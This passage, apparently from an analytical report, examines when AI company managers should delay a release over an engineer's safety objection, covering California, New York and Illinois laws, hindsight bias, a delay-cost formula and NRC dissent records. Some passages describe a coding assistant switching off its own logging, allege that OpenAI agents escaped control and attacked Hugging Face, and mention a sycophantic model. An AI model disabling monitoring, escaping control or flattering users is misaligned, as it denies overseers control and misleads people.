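People choose whether to talk to reporters, and worried people have more reason to do it. If the two companies had 10,000 employees between them, 25 sources would be 0.25% of the staff, and a reporter could find that many even if nearly everyone else was content. Some sources may work elsewhere. The report is therefore good evidence that the argument exists and of what it is about, but weak evidence of how many employees hold each view.

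Anonymity also makes a warning less useful to the person who decides. A chief executive who reads the article learns that somebody is worried but can't ask them which test result worries them. By early December, the report had been out for less than two weeks, and no company had publicly changed a release because of it.

### What the new state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most important of the new laws for staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework.

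SB 53's protection against retaliation covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The researcher would probably qualify, because she tests models for dangerous behaviour. A product engineer who found the same fault by chance might not qualify, and a contractor would not.

An employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human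 oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control.

The employee also has to tell someone listed in SB 53: the state Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague covered by the law who can investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside organisations such as METR. The product head isn't the researcher's manager, so the researcher should tell her own manager as well.

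If the company punishes the engineer, she has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. If she does, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished her anyway for legitimate reasons. A clear breach of a confidentiality policy could be such a reason, so she should not copy test logs to her own computer.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. A quarterly summary would not stop Monday's launch, but the product head could not keep the report from the board indefinitely.

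Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The three logging failures resemble such deception, but three lapses by a coding assistant would probably not meet the risk condition.

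New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The act has no whistleblower section, so staff in New York rely on section 740 of the state's labor law. Section 740 protects employees, former employees and many contractors who reasonably believe that an employer's conduct is illegal or poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if the danger would cause fewer than 50 casualties.

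Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could find that managers had ignored their company's procedures even if no employee complained. Staff in Illinois can also seek protection from retaliation under the state's general Whistleblower Act, which since 2025 has covered good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

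Regulators can also act without a whistleblower. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, under state unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and quotes current and former employees who warned of a catastrophic loss of control. No court has ruled on these allegations, but the complaint shows that a regulator can use a public warning months after a company has declined to act on it.

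### A strong hunch without proof

None of these laws requires an engineer to prove that a model is dangerous. The "reasonable cause" standard protects an engineer who turns out to be wrong, as long as her belief had a sensible basis. A feeling that something is off, like the one OpenAI's testers had about GPT-4o, would rarely be enough by itself. Three recorded failures and a written explanation of why they matter make a much stronger case. Under SB 53, though, the researcher would also need to explain how an assistant that switches off its logging could contribute to a disaster on the scale the law describes.

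The engineer may have an easier case if the company has broken a promise. If its published framework commits it to monitoring its models' actions, and it releases a model that it knows can switch off the monitoring, she can compare the release with the commitment without having to predict a catastrophe. If the company sells shares to the public, as Anthropic now does, federal law also protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders. Such fraud could include telling investors that safeguards work when managers know they do not.

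An engineer whose hunch falls outside the legal rules for reporting has to rely mostly on the company. SB 53's anonymous channel requires only a good-faith belief, but that belief must concern a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. A company could accept any safety objection through the same channel, give it to someone who can read the test logs, and require an answer before the release date.

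## False alarms, hindsight and when a manager should yield

A company with a channel open to every safety objection will receive some that are wrong. The product head has probably delayed a launch before over an engineer's worry, only for the engineer to find nothing. Famous accidents make managers like him look foolish, partly because of how those accidents became famous.

### What accident reports leave out

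Investigators start with a disaster, so the warnings they find in the files are mostly ones that came true. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, note that people do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turn out well.

Imagine 1,000 releases, of which 20 have a serious fault. Testers object to 12 of the 20 faulty releases and to 98 of the 980 sound ones. If managers overrule every objection and every fault ends in disaster, investigators will write 20 reports and describe 12 ignored warnings. Someone who reads all 20 will learn that testers catch 60% of serious faults. But the reader will not hear about the other 98 objections, and so may conclude that testers who object are nearly always right, when 89% of their objections were false alarms (98 ÷ 110).

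A false alarm sometimes gets into the record by chance. The Rogers Commission described Rockwell's concern about ice on the launch tower because it was investigating the loss of Challenger, which had a different cause. If the shuttle had returned safely, few people would remember the concern.

It is even harder to judge whether a warning was correct when managers heeded it. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody will find out what it would have done to the public. Accident reports are therefore good evidence of how organisations mishandle true warnings, but a manager can't use them to estimate how likely the next warning is to be true.

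### Knowing how it ended

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975, in experiments reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on a little-known event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students received no ending. Others read that one of four possible outcomes had occurred, though for most of them the stated outcome was false. All the students then estimated the chances of each of the four outcomes.

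Students who read a story without its ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average. Those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons with several stories. In every one, readers who were told an outcome rated it more likely than those who weren't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

In another experiment, he asked 80 students to answer as if they did not know the ending. Their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high. The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution from their defeats.

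When hindsight raises people's estimate of a risk by about 11 points, a reasonable decision can look reckless. If a delay is worthwhile above a 10% chance of failure, a manager who sensibly put the chance at 5% may face critics who now think it was 16%. Hindsight also affects how people read OpenAI's history of its warnings. Anyone who knows that its agents went on to attack Hugging Face will see the message board as the obvious clue, but the staff who found it on 27 June did not know an attack would follow.

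Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in which participants are told to ignore the ending. They found a fairly large average effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 people. Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tried the same experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12. A replication record for Fischhoff's 1975 paper lists one more failed attempt. The bias is probably real, but its size is too uncertain to justify subtracting a fixed 11 points from a judgement of a manager.

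Outcome bias differs from hindsight bias because it can appear even when everyone knows the odds. Baron and Hershey asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70.

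This finding has held up better. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the heart case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one ending. On average, they rated the doctor's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure. Most thought the outcome ought to count, but even the 44 who said it should not count rated the decision higher after a success, 1.71 against 0.96. The study used a single medical story, so the gap may be larger or smaller for a product launch.

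Judging a decision by its outcome is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey point out that when outsiders don't know what a decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that the decision was bad. Outsiders are usually in that position with AI companies. Once they have the memos and can see what information the manager had, they no longer have a good excuse for relying on the outcome.

A manager can protect himself, and learn more, by writing down his estimate before the launch. In 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked students to estimate the chances of various events on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, the students remembered giving higher chances than they had to events they believed had happened. If the assistant fails, the product head and the colleague who blamed the test set-up may both sincerely remember being worried all along.

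### When a delay is worth its cost

A manager should hold a release if

p × H > C

where p is the chance of a serious fault now that someone has objected, H is the harm a delay would prevent if there is a fault, and C is the cost of the delay. H and C should include harm and benefit to people outside the company.

With the invented figures above, 2% of releases have a serious fault, and testers object to 60% of faulty releases and 10% of sound ones. The chance of a fault after an objection is:

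p = (0.02 × 0.6) ÷ (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.1) = 0.012 ÷ 0.110 ≈ 11%

After an objection, the chance of a fault is 10.9%, more than five times what it was before, but the release is still probably sound. A delay is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent is more than about nine times the cost of the delay (1 ÷ 0.109 ≈ 9.2). If a two-week delay costs $500,000, the harm has to exceed about $4.6 million. When testers raise no objection, the chance of a fault falls to 0.9%, and the harm would have to be about 111 times the cost of the delay.

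The answer depends heavily on how often testers object to sound releases:

| Sound releases that draw an objection | Chance of a serious fault after an objection | Preventable harm that justifies a $500,000 delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | $0.9 million |
| 5% | 20% | $2.5 million |
| 10% | 11% | $4.6 million |
| 30% | 4% | $12.8 million |
| 60% | 2% | $25 million |

In the bottom row, testers object to sound and faulty releases equally often, so the manager learns nothing from an objection. The share of releases that are faulty matters about as much. If it were 5% instead of 2%, an objection from the original testers would raise the chance of a fault to 24%, compared with only about 3% if it were 0.5%.

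The size of the harm can reverse the decision. Yielding to all 110 objections would cost $55 million in delays. If each fault would do $20 million of preventable damage, yielding would avoid $240 million of harm. If each would do $2 million, yielding would avoid only $24 million, and the company would do better to override the objections.

H is only the harm that this particular delay would prevent, not all the harm a fault could do. Suppose a fault would do $1 billion of damage and a delay costs $500,000. If two more weeks of testing have a 5% chance of finding the fault, H is $50 million and the delay is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 1%. The company should then wait after an objection and go ahead without one. If H were the full $1 billion, the threshold would be 0.05%, and every release should wait even if nobody objected. Engineers also know where to look after an objection,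 so they are more likely to find something during a delay.

Instead of delaying the release by two weeks, the manager can often take the less disruptive step of asking an equally good second team to test it independently. If that team also objects, the chance of a fault rises from 11% to 42%; otherwise it falls to about 5%. If the preventable harm from a fault is five times the harm from delay, he should wait only when the chance of a fault is above 20%, so he would release after one objection and hold after two.

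A manager who follows the rule will still sometimes release a faulty product. If the preventable harm is $2 million, he is right to overrule an ordinary objection, but about one time in nine the objector will turn out to be correct. Investigators will then find a dated warning that the manager overruled. They will not see the eight or so similar warnings that proved false unless he kept a record of them.

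The researcher's three recorded runs give the product head more evidence than her objection alone would. He should ask how often a sound model would produce similar results, because the less often it would, the more weight her objection deserves.

### Why the inputs are hard to know for AI

An AI company could estimate its testers' false-alarm rate by recording every objection and what happened next, but it releases too few models for the estimate to be precise. If testers had objected to 4 of 40 sound releases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 3% to 24%. With the other figures unchanged, the chance of a fault after an objection would then be between about 5% and 30%.

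The company also has to know which releases were sound. A model may do damage for months before anyone traces it to the model, as OpenAI found when the version of GPT-4o it had restored was also sycophantic. Old records also become less useful as the models change. Testers who were good at finding rude answers in a chatbot may be poor at predicting what an agent will do with access to a customer's servers.

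H is probably the hardest to estimate. Most faults do little damage, but a few could do an enormous amount, so the average damage from past incidents will be too low an estimate until the first very bad one happens.

The product head can still use the rule with ranges. Suppose he thinks the chance of a fault is between 5% and 30%, and the preventable harm is $20 million. A $500,000 delay is worthwhile if the chance is above 2.5%, so he should wait even if the true chance is only 5%. If the harm is only $3 million, the threshold rises to about 17%. His range includes chances on both sides of that, so he can't tell whether to wait, and further testing is worth some money because it could change his decision. The calculation takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of machine learning, although he will need to ask the researcher for some of the numbers.

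### Harm that cannot be undone

Managers at software companies often release early because they can restore the old version. This reasoning is sound when withdrawing the model stops the damage. If a fault costs customers $50,000 a day and the company would notice and reverse it within four days, customers would lose at most $200,000. If a delay would cost more than that, the company should release the product even if it is sure the fault is there, as long as the customers agree or are compensated.

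The argument fails when withdrawing a release would not undo the damage. An assistant might delete a customer's only copy of its records or send the customer's trade secrets to a stranger, and restoring last month's version would undo neither. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded. In such cases a manager should count the full harm, even if the company could withdraw the release within an hour.

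If the product head delays the assistant, he can still release it two weeks later, knowing more, but he can't undo permanent harm once he has released it. This is a reason to demand more than a narrow margin in favour of release. The rule also becomes less suitable as the harm grows, because it balances losses on some releases against gains on others. A company can't offset a loss that destroys it with gains elsewhere, and its later successes do nothing for the people its product kills. For harms like these, a limit set in advance is safer than a new calculation before every launch.

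But a delay can also do permanent harm. If the new assistant is better at finding security holes, two more weeks with the old one may leave a hospital's system open to an attack the new one would have prevented. Engineers who object seldom have to estimate this harm, and the people affected won't know that an earlier release would have helped them. The product head is entitled to take these people into account, but he should be able to say who they are.

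### How often formal dissent is upheld

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes unusually detailed information on dissent among its staff. Employees can refuse to agree to a draft decision, which the agency calls non-concurrence. They can also challenge an established position by filing a differing professional opinion, which a panel reviews before a senior manager decides.

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rarely use either of its two formal procedures for dissent. The NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions in about ten years, of which it had decided 24. It makes hundreds or thousands of decisions a year. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that staff use the two procedures a combined total of about ten times a year or fewer. Staff settle most disagreements in conversation, so they object far more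 often than these figures show.

How often the dissenters win is much less clear. The closest thing to a count comes from a review for the NRC (2002), in which a panel searched 47 cases filed since 1994 for employees who deserved recognition. It judged that the employees in 13 cases, or 28%, had made a significant enough contribution, including six whom the agency had already recognised. Of the seven new names, two had changed a regulatory decision for the better. The panel didn't say how many of the other cases had also changed a decision, so 28% is not a success rate. It is higher than the 11% in the worked example, as expected, because most weak objections probably never reach a formal filing.

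A refused dissent may also be partly right. After an emergency generator exploded during a test at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona in December 2016, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) let one of the plant's reactors run without it for up to 62 days, although the licence allowed only ten. Troy Pruett, a senior NRC manager, filed two dissents, but a majority of the panel that reviewed them supported the approval. According to Lochbaum's *NRC's Decision Making* (2017), the panel also made 18 observations. It found that staff had departed from guidance against even reviewing requests for more than 14 days, and that they had refused a very similar request from another plant. Lochbaum, who wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the NRC, could not see how the panel had found so many reasons to agree with Pruett and then ruled against him.

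Some dissenters want less caution. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* describes a panel that agreed with a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) employee who thought the agency had wrongly penalised the Cooper plant in Nebraska. Another panel partly supported someone who thought the agency had been too lenient with a plant in Washington State. That panel wrote in the NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018) that it could not understand why staff had accepted part of the operator's review.

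Comparable figures for aviation and medicine are even scarcer. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, compared the NRC's procedures with those at NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic branch and the Food and Drug Administration's drug-review centre. Apart from surveying staff, none of the three measured how well its procedure worked. Harrison also warns against reading much into the number of dissents, which can rise or fall for good or bad reasons. For example, it may fall because managers settle disagreements earlier or because people have given up.

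The NRC's managers fairly complain that dissents take too long. Non-concurrences have historically taken 59 business days, and the agency did not always meet its target of 135 for deciding differing professional opinions. Mike King, its executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that many of the issues "are not all that safety significant". In *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, Lutz and Cole (2025), who held a workshop with former NRC commissioners, managers and staff, recommend matching the effort spent on a dissent to its importance for safety. They work for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which wants faster licensing of new reactors, but Harrison had reported wide agreement on the same point inside the agency.

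In March 2026, the NRC began ranking each dissent by safety significance and set targets of 11 to 15 business days for non-concurrences and 11 to 21 for differing professional opinions. Two trial cases averaged 7.5 days. Faster reviews help objectors as well as managers. If the harm from waiting is proportional to time, cutting a review from 135 days to 21 lowers C by 84%, and a much smaller danger then justifies a pause. The ranking is the weak point because it can misjudge a danger, as NASA's managers did when they sorted problems by importance and put falling foam among the repairs.

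### Yielding to every objection

A manager who always yields gives every engineer a veto. Someone who wants two more weeks to finish a favourite feature, or who dislikes the whole product, can delay a release by mentioning safety. They can do this without lying, by reporting doubts they would otherwise have kept to themselves. If this raises the share of sound releases that draw an objection from 10% to 30%, the chance that an objection points to a serious fault falls from 11% to 4%, and honest warnings become less believable.

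The argument is logical, but the NRC's experience suggests that few people object to gain an advantage when objecting could harm them at work. In a survey of NRC staff who had filed formal objections, three quarters reported poor performance reviews afterwards and 63% felt excluded from work activities, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). A later NRC survey had more favorable results, but it included only people who still worked at the agency. Eight of nine who had filed differing professional opinions said they were treated fairly, and six had received an award. Neither survey tests what would happen under a manager who always yields to objections, because the NRC often rejects them.

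Punishing people who object would discourage honest objections as well as strategic ones. A manager does better to make weak objections easy to identify, by asking what result would settle the question and keeping a record of how earlier objections turned out.

The product head can therefore take an objection seriously without immediately giving up the date. If he had sent the researcher's three runs to a second team on Wednesday, he might have had that team's answer by Friday.
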